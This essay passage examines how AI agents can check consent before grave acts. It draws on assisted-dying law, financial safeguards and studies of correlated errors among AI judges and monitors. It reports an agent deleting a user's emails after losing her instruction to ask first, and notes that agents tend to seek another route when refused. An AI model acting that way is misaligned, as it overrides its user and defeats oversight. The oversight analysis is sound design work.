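Suppose an act goes ahead only if two assessors approve it, and each of them wrongly passes a share *e* of the requests that lack valid consent. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one assessor's mistake gives no clue about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The chance that both wrongly pass an invalid request is

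*e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

Here *e*² is the chance that two unrelated mistakes coincide, and the rest comes from whatever misleads both assessors. If each assessor misses one invalid request in five (*e* = 0.2) and their errors are independent, both miss 4% of invalid requests (0.2²). If *r* is 0.6, both miss about 14% (0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16). The second assessor then catches only about a third of the invalid requests that the first one misses, instead of four-fifths.

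A second assessor also causes more valid requests to be blocked, because an objection from either assessor is enough to block a request. In the table, each assessor is assumed to block 5% of valid requests.

| Correlation of errors | Invalid requests that both pass | Valid requests that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Two doctors may make the same mistake because they trained together, because one reads the other's notes first, or because one chose the other for being agreeable. Even doctors who have never met may both be misled by a wife whose husband has coached her answers. The second doctor is therefore most useful if he learns something the first did not, for example by seeing her without her husband or ringing the doctor who has known her for years. He should also write down his own view before he reads his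 colleague's.

### Second opinions in the Netherlands and Belgium

Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016) examined 66 published Dutch reports of assisted deaths among psychiatric patients. The consulted doctors disagreed in 16 cases (24%). Those patients still had an assisted death, because a Dutch doctor must hear an independent colleague's opinion but need not follow it. The doctors may have resolved some of these disagreements before the death. The reports cover only requests that ended in an assisted death, so they can't show how often a second opinion stopped a request.

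In seven of the 66 cases, no independent psychiatrist gave an opinion. Current Dutch guidance requires an opinion from a psychiatrist competent in the patient's condition, according to *Case report: Organ donation after euthanasia for psychiatric suffering*.

Doctors had earlier refused an assisted death to 21 of the 66 patients. Three later persuaded the doctor who had refused, and 18 received one from a doctor who was new to them. Fourteen of the 18 went through the End-of-Life Clinic, a mobile service for patients whose own doctors will not help. Critics call this doctor-shopping. Some of the first doctors may have had good reasons to doubt the request. Others may have objected to assisted dying for any psychiatric patient, in which case the new doctor corrected a wrong refusal.

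Independence between doctors protects a patient less when only one of them has to say yes. If each doctor wrongly approves 20% of invalid requests and their errors are independent, a patient who takes an invalid request to three doctors has a 49% chance of being approved by at least one. If all three always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 20%. A new doctor should form a view before reading the earlier refusal, then explain in writing why the case deserves a different answer. This rule is better than banning further attempts, which would make every wrong refusal permanent.

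To avoid relying on agreeable colleagues, the Netherlands has a network called SCEN, run by the Royal Dutch Medical Association, which trains doctors to give the independent opinion. A doctor who needs one contacts the network and gets a consultant who is on duty. Shared training could make the consultants' errors more alike, but it may still be worthwhile. If training halves *e* from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises *r* from 0 to 0.3, two assessors both miss 3.7% of invalid requests instead of 4%, and each assessor alone also misses fewer.

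*Euthanasia for people with psychiatric disorders or dementia in Belgium* found that the second doctor was a general practitioner in 69% of the mood disorder cases it analysed, though Belgian law also requires a specialist when death is not near. Such specialists can be hard to find. According to *Belgian psychiatrists' attitudes towards, and readiness to engage in, euthanasia assessment procedures*, most of the psychiatrists surveyed wanted assisted dying to stay legal for psychiatric patients, but only a minority were willing to take an active part. When few doctors are willing to take part, those who are will often know one another.

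That was the complaint in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mortier v. Belgium* (2022). A woman the court calls G.T. had had depression for about forty years. Her general practitioner did not want to lead the procedure and referred her to a professor who agreed to. The first psychiatrist the professor consulted thought her request premature and suggested she see a colleague. G.T. could not reach the colleague at first, and the professor sent her to another psychiatrist. In February 2012 that psychiatrist and the colleague both concluded that doctors could help her die.

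The professor chaired an association that trained doctors in end-of-life care, and both approving psychiatrists belonged to it. G.T. gave the association €2,500 soon after they approved her request. Her son argued that the psychiatrists were not independent of the professor.

The judges held that consulted doctors must be independent in practice as well as formally. They found that membership in the same association did not prove a lack of independence, since many Belgian doctors had trained with it, and that the donation was too small and too late in the process to indicate a conflict of interest. The ruling is reasonable about proof, but honest doctors who share training and an outlook can also share mistakes. Someone designing a procedure therefore has good reason to seek the second opinion outside the association, even where no court would require it.

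### Language models make the same mistakes

The obvious second assessor for an AI agent is another AI model, perhaps from a different company. Several studies since 2025 have measured how much models' errors overlap, and most results are discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

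In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts *n* voters with average error correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average error correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

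When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 people as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. He estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent votes on the same tasks.

His models are old, but newer ones do no better on this measure. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each assessor is wrong 8% of the time, the formula for two assessors gives nearly the same ratio, about 7.4. On a second set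 of pairs, from a dataset about safe answers, the correlation was 0.60, so the *r* of 0.6 in the example above is realistic.

Choosing a model from a different family helps in some tests. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model-prompt combinations to check product labels, reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found almost no difference, and his three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different, cheaper kind of judge.

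*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlations, 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. These figures overstate the models' similarity, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies tested models on judging capacity or pressure. The correlation could be lower for these judgments, or higher if every model accepts what a fluent user says.

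### Using a second model anyway

At a correlation of 0.6, a second model still catches some wrong passes and costs little to run, but the agent's operator should not treat its approval as independent.

Giving the models different evidence is one way to reduce the overlap. The first could question the user while the second reads only the records of sleep, spending and contacts that the user has agreed to share. The second should not see the first one's reasoning, since a checker that reads the agent's argument for going ahead may approve it because it would have made the same argument. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy.

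Another option is to add weaker models, which make different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of small models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small models made many more mistakes.

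Disagreement between models is a sign that their judgment is less reliable. Kohli's panel of models was right 91% of the time when unanimous and 63% when any model disagreed. An agent could therefore refer a case to a person whenever its two models disagree. To estimate how many invalid requests this would miss, developers would need a few hundred test conversations in which actors play users with and without valid consent. They would then count the invalid requests that both models approved.

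### Compliance reviews in Ontario

A reviewer can also act as a second assessor after the fact. From 2018 to 2023, the office of Ontario's chief coroner recorded 428 possible violations in its reviews of assisted deaths, according to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine. The office referred four to the college that regulates doctors and none to the police. In 2023 it recorded 178, which is about 4% of that year's assisted deaths in Ontario if each concerned a different person.

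People disagree about how serious these were. Alexander Raikin, whose report for *The New Atlantis* publicised the figures, argues in The Hub's *A quarter of all Ontario MAID providers may have violated the Criminal Code* (2024) that nobody is acting on possible crimes. Schadenberg, the opposition campaigner, called it "a cover-up of mammoth proportions" (Catholic World Report, 2024). The coroner's office had classed all but the four referred cases as lower-level, and some involved failures to meet federal reporting requirements. The Catholic Register's *MAiD non-compliance goes unpunished* (2024) describes an early paper, co-written by the chief coroner, that discussed clinicians' duty to tell the pharmacist what the drugs were for. Chantal Perrot, a doctor who provides assisted deaths, said she had never heard of anyone receiving one who should not have. Schadenberg (2024) quotes her remark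 to dispute it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as serious. Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a clinician to knowingly skip certain safeguards. Failing to notify the pharmacist can therefore be a crime even when the patient had capacity and had wanted to die for a year. The total of 428 cases doesn't show how many involved someone who did not qualify or had not validly chosen, which is the important number for judging consent. Policy Options adds that Ontario's death review committee has since found failures to apply the 90-day waiting period. That is more serious than a missing notice, because the period is meant to give clinicians time to explore other relief. The province has now defined clearer steps for escalating concerns, according to the Government of Ontario's *Oversight of medically assisted deaths in Ontario*. The public would learn more from a yearly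 count of each type of breach than from the total that both sides quote.

### Cases that reviewers never see

Reviewers depend on doctors to report what they did. Smets and colleagues (2010) surveyed doctors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and estimated that they had reported only about half of all euthanasia cases in 2007. Doctors also handled the unreported cases less carefully, consulting a colleague in 55% of them, compared with 98% of the reported ones. Many of the patients who died without a second opinion therefore had no later review either.

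A written request was missing in 88% of unreported cases and 18% of reported ones. *Assisted death in eating disorders* describes this gap as a failure to meet eligibility criteria, but a patient can be eligible and sincere without signing anything. Few of the doctors seem to have been hiding cases they knew they should report. Those who regarded their act as euthanasia reported it in 93% of cases, and most of the others had classified it as something else, such as treating symptoms.

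Reporting is better in the Netherlands, where doctors reported 81% of cases in 2015, up from 54% in 2001, according to *Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide in Patients With Multiple Geriatric Syndromes*.

An agent can log every action automatically, so nobody has to remember to file a report. But it can still misclassify an action, as the Flemish doctors did. If it treats cancelling a dialysis session as a routine calendar change, it won't check consent or flag the action for review. Auditors therefore need to sample actions the agent treated as routine as well as those it marked as grave.

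### The reviewer who had carried out the act

G.T. died in April 2012. Two months later the Belgian federal commission examined and approved the report from the professor, who co-chaired the commission.

The commission had looked only at the anonymous part of the report. The Belgian government told the European Court of Human Rights that a doctor who recognised his own case would stay silent. The judges found no sign that the professor had stayed silent or withdrawn. They ruled that the review lacked independence, whatever his actual influence, because the law let a doctor vote on his own case and left it to him whether to stay silent. They suggested appointing more members than sit on any one case, so that the doctor concerned can stay away.

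The judges did not find the death itself unlawful, and a Belgian criminal investigation that reopened in 2019 found that it had met the legal conditions. But the prosecutor apparently took no investigative steps during the first investigation, which lasted about three years, and the case closed more than six and a half years after the son's criminal complaint.

A company that is the only reviewer of its own agent's decisions is in the same position as the professor. Removing users' names from the logs protects the users, but outside reviewers still need to know which company and model made each decision, so that those with a stake in the decision can step aside.

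### What review can do once the harm is done

If the harm was financial, a later review can at least lead to compensation. Otherwise its value lies in preventing the next case.

*How does regulation influence euthanasia practice in Belgium?* notes that criminal trials have influenced how Belgian doctors practise. The prospect of a trial may lead the company behind an AI agent to test it more carefully, though it will not deter the agent itself.

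Developers can correct software much faster than a medical board can correct a profession, since one update reaches every user. But a flaw also affects every user until developers find it. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 grave instructions a day and wrongly approves 1% of them. A yearly review would find the problem after as many as 3,650 wrong approvals, and a weekly review after about 70.

Reviewers also have to read enough cases. If they check a random sample of 300 approvals and find no wrong ones, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no wrong approvals about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong approval they read.

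### Trusted contacts

A person the user has named in advance can help before the harm happens. American brokerage firms have had to ask customers to name such a person since 2018. FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the details of an adult it may contact about the account, though a customer who declines can still open the account. The firm must tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with that person, such as possible exploitation, the customer's health, or who holds a power of attorney.

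The trusted contact gets no control over the money. In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, and about half of the others said they would be willing to. FINRA wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact", and to let customers name one person for all their accounts at a firm.

AI companies have begun to copy the idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult nominate another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring flags a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message, without chat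 details, saying self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The feature works only on personal accounts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*.

It would not help the sleepless investor, since it covers only self-harm. It might also respond wrongly to the dialysis patient. Someone who calmly refuses treatment after months of thought may not be in crisis, and may not want a company to tell their brother. G.T. had refused further contact with her son and said she was afraid of him. The European court found that her doctors had acted lawfully in respecting her privacy by not involving him.

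The most serious danger is that the contact is the abuser. A controlling husband may be the only person his wife could name, or may have set up her phone and named himself. An alert would tell him that she has been confiding in someone. In a romance fraud, the contact could be the "fiancé" who wants the money. Brokerage firms need not notify a contact they reasonably believe is the exploiter, but an agent may not know that the contact is the exploiter.

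To lower this risk, an agent can let the user name two people who don't live together, and keep a private list of people it must never contact. It should ignore any contact whom the user added in the last few weeks or who would gain from the instruction. Before it sends anything, it should ask the user, "Is it safe for me to message Daniel about this?" The user must be able to remove a contact immediately, without that contact finding out. A manic user could misuse this by removing his sister from his contacts an hour before he moves his savings. That is a reason for the agent to ask him about the removal, but not to call her against his wishes.

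The agent should ask the contact for information, not permission. For example, a user's sister may know that he has been awake for three nights, which neither of the agent's models could detect from his confident answers. But she may also dislike his plan, and that alone should not stop it, because the money is his.

### Bringing in a person in the treatment case

The user who wants to cancel all dialysis will often not need another person's approval. If they wrote to their kidney doctor in March, understand that they will die and show no sign of being pressured, the agent can carry out the instruction after the short wait. It should still send the cancellation to a member of the clinic's staff, as well as through the booking system, and say whether the user would welcome a call, so that somebody who knows the patient sees the decision without the agent delaying it further.

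The agent should involve a person before it cancels if the user's answers still raise doubt after it asks again, if its two models disagree, or if someone else may be steering the user. It should also involve a person if the user can't use a phone and relies on the agent to reach the clinic, because a mistake might otherwise go unnoticed.

The best person to ask is usually a nurse or doctor at the dialysis clinic. They can hear whether the user sounds muddled, order a blood test and compare today's wish with earlier ones. They also know of options the agent might miss, such as shorter sessions or treatment at home. They may favor keeping a patient on treatment, so the agent should ask them whether the user can make this decision, not whether it is the right one.

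The agent should ask the user before it contacts the clinic. If the user says no and the doubt remains, it can leave the bookings in place, explain why, and give the user the clinic's number. In a suicidal crisis, the agent should instead help the user reach a crisis service or emergency help immediately.

If the clinic doesn't answer at 2 a.m., the company that runs the agent needs its own trained staff on call. They should have the authority to hold the cancellation until the clinic opens, but not to decide that the user must continue treatment. They should read the user's words and record their own view before they see the agent's verdict. They also need enough time for each case, since a reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each.

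### What to log

FINRA requires brokerage firms that hold a suspicious payment to record the request, the reasons for suspicion, the name and title of the employee who authorised the hold, the notices sent, the internal review and the grounds for any extension. An agent's log for the treatment case could follow the same pattern.

| What the agent records | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
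| The instruction in the user's words, with its time and source | Whether the user gave it, and whether the agent acted only on what it covered |
| The facts and alternatives the agent presented | Whether the user was informed, and whether the agent steered them |
| Each question and answer | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
| Each model's version and separate verdict | How often the models make the same mistake |
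| Who else the agent contacted, with what permission, and their reply | Whether it respected the user's privacy and consulted someone independent |
| The name or staff number of any human who decided | Who is accountable, and whether one reviewer approves everything |
| What the agent did, and any later complaint or reversal | Whether it wrongly passed or blocked the request |

The agent must not be able to edit this log. The auditors should come from outside the company, and there should be enough of them that anyone who worked on the model can stay off its cases. They should read blocked requests as carefully as approved ones, because a dialysis patient who gave up trying to cancel treatment after the agent's fourth question may never complain, and will otherwise appear in the records only as someone who kept their appointments.

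## Final confirmation, withdrawal and instructions given in advance

Many systems request consent again just before the agent acts, because the user may have changed their mind or learned something new since first consenting. This is the last chance to prevent an action that should not have passed the consent check. An auditor who later finds the mistake in the log cannot undo it.

In assisted dying in Oregon and Switzerland, the person performs the last act themselves. This confirms their consent, because they can stop if they have changed their mind. In Canada a clinician nearly always performs it, and might never learn of a change of mind without asking. An AI agent is in the clinician's position because it carries out the last step itself.

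### Canada's waiver of final consent

Canada requires people to give express consent immediately before an assisted death, to stop them dying after they have changed their minds. Until 2021 this rule had no exceptions, so anyone who lost capacity before giving that consent could not go ahead, however often they had asked. Audrey Parker had breast cancer that had spread to her bones and a tumour on her brain, and she feared the tumour would leave her unable to give the final consent, an MP told Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2020). So she chose to die earlier than she would otherwise have wanted, according to Dying With Dignity Canada, which campaigns for wider access.

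Parliament responded in March 2021 with *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2021), which allows a person to waive final consent by prior agreement. The waiver is only for people on track 1 whom assessors have approved and who risk losing capacity. The person and the clinician agree in writing on a day, and the clinician may go ahead on or before that day if the person has lost capacity. The waiver ends permanently if the person then refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures, but an involuntary reaction to touch does not count as refusal or resistance.

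The change is narrow because the person has consented to one act, by one clinician, by a stated date, after a full assessment. The advance requests in Bill C-41 would go much further, since someone could write a request years before the situation it describes.

### The Dutch dementia case

The Dutch euthanasia act of 2002 already allows a doctor to act on a written request if the patient made it while capable and can no longer express their will. In April 2016 a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague acted on such a request from a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The doctor became the first to be prosecuted since the act took effect. Buijsen's *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* describes the case.

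The woman dreaded ending up like her mother, who had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own diagnosis she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She told her general practitioner that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to enter a nursing home, and often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now". She never asked for it to be carried out, and probably lost the capacity to do so during that year.

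After she entered the nursing home, her husband asked the doctor there to act on the document. The doctor consulted two independent colleagues. When the doctor asked the woman whether she wanted to die, she replied several times that it had not got that bad yet. The doctor did not tell the woman about the plan, and secretly sedated her so that she would not resist. The woman woke and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the doctor finished.

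Five bodies judged the case.

| Body | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The doctor had not met the requirements of due care | The two versions of the request conflicted, and she should have stopped when the woman moved |
| Regional disciplinary board | Reprimand | The request was ambiguous, and the doctor never tried to discuss her plan with the woman |
| Central disciplinary board | Reduced the reprimand to a warning | The doctor had investigated thoroughly and involved many colleagues |
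| District court | Acquittal | Asking a patient without capacity to confirm the request would defeat its purpose |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Upheld the acquittal and annulled the warning | Doctors may interpret an imperfect request in the light of the circumstances |

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a written advance request must specifically ask for euthanasia in the event of advanced dementia, and that the patient must be suffering unbearably. The patient's later words or behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if they show that the patient is not in the condition the request describes. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020), in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, add that a change of mind cancels the request if the patient still has capacity, and that a patient who seems content does not qualify for euthanasia. Once the patient has lost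 capacity, however, a spoken "no" does not automatically withdraw the request. The review committees relaxed their guidance to match later that year (DutchNews.nl, *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients*, 2020).

Buijsen thinks both of the Supreme Court's rulings are fundamentally flawed. The act applies to patients who can no longer express their will. Read literally, that covers only patients who are deeply unconscious, and this woman could talk. The court based its wider reading on parliamentary papers about twenty years old. But the literal reading would make written requests nearly useless in dementia, a condition the legislators had explicitly mentioned.

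A second objection is that nobody asked the woman. The regional disciplinary board pointed out that even the Dutch rules on compulsory treatment require doctors to first seek the patient's agreement in a way that suits the patient's abilities. The doctor said she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said no. The district court saw no point in asking someone who could not decide. But an answer that doesn't count as a decision can still be evidence of how the patient feels, and the Supreme Court's test depends on that evidence. Under Canada's waiver, the woman's attempt to sit up would have required the clinician to stop and work out whether she was resisting.

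It is also unclear why she changed the wording. "When I consider the time right" may mean that she wanted to keep the decision for herself. Somebody could have asked her in January 2015, when she could probably still have explained.

Dutch doctors reported 947 assisted deaths of people with dementia from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 relied on a written request made in advance. The other patients could still ask for themselves.

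### Whether the earlier self may bind the later one

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of following the earlier request. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or being free of pain, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole go well. Someone with advanced dementia still has experiential interests but can no longer form or revise critical ones. Dworkin concluded that others should still follow the convictions the person held while capable, an idea he called precedent autonomy.

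Dworkin's test case was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness, or even asking to be killed. He thought that ignoring the document would violate her autonomy, though he accepted that there might be other reasons not to carry it out.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people have no overall view of their life, and that Dworkin gives too much authority to those who do. People who sign such documents also have to guess what dementia will be like. A patient with cancer can change her mind as she learns what the illness involves, but Margo cannot revise her document when she turns out to enjoy her days. Dresser would put the patient's present interests first. Some philosophers go further and doubt that Margo is the same person as the woman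 who signed, though people rarely apply that idea consistently, since they would still expect Margo to own her house.

The Dutch Supreme Court took a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. An earlier request for euthanasia remains valid after the patient loses capacity, as Dworkin wanted, but, as Dresser would want, a contented patient like Margo may not be given euthanasia. The woman in The Hague was a harder case than Margo. The courts accepted that she was suffering, although one doctor had seen her cheerful.

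### Asking in advance to be stopped

Some people ask others in advance to stop them during a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a psychiatric patient consents in advance to treatment or admission that they expect to refuse when ill. The second name refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) explains why such a directive appeals to someone who knows that their next episode of mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage.

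According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient signs a self-binding directive with a member of the treatment team and cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. In their interview study with Dutch patients and professionals, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports that 82% of 565 people with the condition, mostly in the UK, were in favour of these directives. Most of those in favour explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. The study collected views and didn't measure how often a directive has prevented harm.

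The main worry is that a directive does most good early in an episode, when the patient may still have capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that such contracts are often meant to apply to someone who is most likely legally competent. In that case, the patient's earlier decision overrides a later one that they are competent to make.

Gambling self-exclusion avoids this problem by not assessing anyone. In Britain, a person who joins the GAMSTOP scheme loses access to every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years, and cannot cancel early. After that period, the block stays in place until they ask to lift it. Studies of self-exclusion generally find that people gamble less after joining, but people join when they already want to stop, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to the block. Some also keep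 gambling on unlicensed sites.

A gambler who regrets joining a self-exclusion scheme loses some months of betting, while a patient who would have regretted an old request for euthanasia loses their life. An agent can therefore give more authority to an earlier instruction to hold back than to an earlier instruction to do something irreversible. The difference is smaller in psychiatry, where following the earlier instruction means forced treatment, which seriously harms some patients.

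### Standing instructions to agents

Users often give agents standing instructions, such as "reorder this when it runs out" or "sell if the price drops below ten". They also start tasks that run for days. By the time the agent acts, the user may have fallen ill, lost their job or changed their mind.

An agent can also lose the instruction to ask first. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent connected to her inbox to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent lost her instruction when the software condensed its conversation history. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The software that carries out actions should enforce a rule like hers, so that it holds even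 if the model loses the instruction.

### How people treat approval prompts

Even when an agent does ask, people quickly stop paying attention, an effect psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same security warning.

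Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 102 people who installed phone apps over three weeks and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps that asked for risky permissions. By the end, people who always saw the same warning rejected 55%, and people whose warning changed in appearance rejected 76%. Ignoring a warning had no consequences in the experiment, so some participants may have reasonably concluded that the warnings could be safely ignored.

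The largest published figures on agents come from coding. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

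The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That check looks for destructive or unrequested actions. It would not help with an instruction that harms the user, where the user did ask for the action and the doubt is about their consent.

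The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan gives them something to disagree with, whereas a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts that don't explain a command's effects help lead people to allow everything. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they pressed "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompt.

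Nobody seems to have published an equivalent approval rate for browsing agents. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried ChatGPT's browser agent in early summer 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found no way to set permissions for it.

Rules that users set in advance may protect them less than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Others first set a rule for each type of action ("allow", "ask" or "never"), and chose "ask" four times in five. When the agent then asked about any of the seven, they approved 67%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because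 people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, but the group with rules still blocked fewer of the seven actions overall. Users who choose "ask" postpone the decision to a moment when they may give it little thought.

Removing the prompts altogether can also lead to worse decisions. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four with and without a confirmation step before each move. Players preferred the version without confirmation and thought they played better in it. But in the balanced part of the experiment, which had 39 players, they won 9.5% of games without confirmation and 21.2% with it. Playing a game is very different from making a decision about a pension, but the result suggests that an agent's designers can't rely on users' preferences to judge whether a confirmation is useful.

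### A confirmation that tests something

An "Approve" button is close to worthless for confirming a grave act. A better confirmation would have four features, which no trial has yet tested together.

A good final confirmation names the consequence of the action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, but 24% when the prompt showed the user's original instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. A plain log of the same facts lowered the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts, and the remaining difference could be chance. The prompt that explained the combined effect also reduced approval of legitimate actions from 92% to 86%.

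The final confirmation needs an answer in the user's own words. This is a one-question version of teach-back, and nobody can answer it by reflex. The evidence for making people think before they accept a computer's suggestion is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), asking them to commit to their own judgement first has reduced overreliance in some tasks, but three such measures failed in a study of psychiatric risk decisions. The agent should therefore check what the answer says rather than accept any reply.

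As in Oregon, withdrawing should not require capacity, so any "no", "wait" or "stop", from any device, should halt the act at once. Yet only six of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. A refusal must also apply to the outcome and not just to one step, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If a user says "don't sell the flat", for example, the agent must not look for a different estate agent.

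The agent should treat silence as refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise advises pausing if the user does not respond. This rule applies only to the harmful act. If a user in hospital stops answering, the agent should keep paying their rent and reordering their insulin, because stopping would harm them.

The agent should also tell the user what has changed since they gave the instruction. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. A standing instruction that no longer fits the user's life is a silent fault, and the agent may be the only one able to point it out.

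### A standing instruction in the savings case

Suppose the user in the savings case gave a different instruction in January, when he was well rested: "If this fund ever falls by 30%, put all my retirement savings into it." He understood the risk, and the agent's checks raised no doubt. He loses his job in August, and in October the fund falls by 30% at four in the morning.

The user's consent in January was real, but he still had a salary then. The agent should write: "The fund has fallen 30%. In January you asked me to put all your retirement savings into it if that happened. That's now £84,000, and I couldn't get it back once it's invested. Your salary has stopped since then. What would you like to do, and what would you live on if the fund failed? If I don't hear from you, I'll leave the money where it is."

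If the user replies "Leave it", the matter is settled, but "Yes" leaves the second question unanswered, so the agent asks it once more. If he replies, "All of it. The flat's paid off and we can live on my wife's pension", he has taken the new facts into account, and the agent should invest the money unless something else raises doubt.

If he sleeps until nine and the price has recovered by then, the silence rule has cost him a profit he had planned for. The agent can reduce that cost by agreeing with him in January on a sum he could afford to lose, which it may invest without checking again. It can also give the instruction an end date, so that it doesn't carry out a forgotten plan three years later.

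He could also limit himself in advance by telling the agent never to move more than £1,000 on a night when he hasn't slept, whatever he says at the time. The agent should follow this instruction. If he tries to lift the limit at 3 a.m., the change should take effect the next evening, much as a gambler cannot leave GAMSTOP on impulse. The agent doesn't need to prove that he lacks capacity that night, because he chose a rule that depends on sleep and it only delays him, since he can still ring his pension provider in the morning.

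### A withdrawn request in the assisted-dying case

The terminally ill user has asked the agent to help with the request and book the assessors. The first appointment is on Thursday. On Tuesday night the user writes, "I don't want to do this any more."

If the user withdraws the request, the agent should stop at once. It should not ask why, remind the user how sure they were earlier, or test whether they are thinking clearly. It should halt everything it has set in motion, including queued emails, reminders and any work it has passed to other agents. If a doctor already has the request, the agent should offer to tell the doctor that the user has withdrawn it, since the doctor may otherwise believe it still stands.

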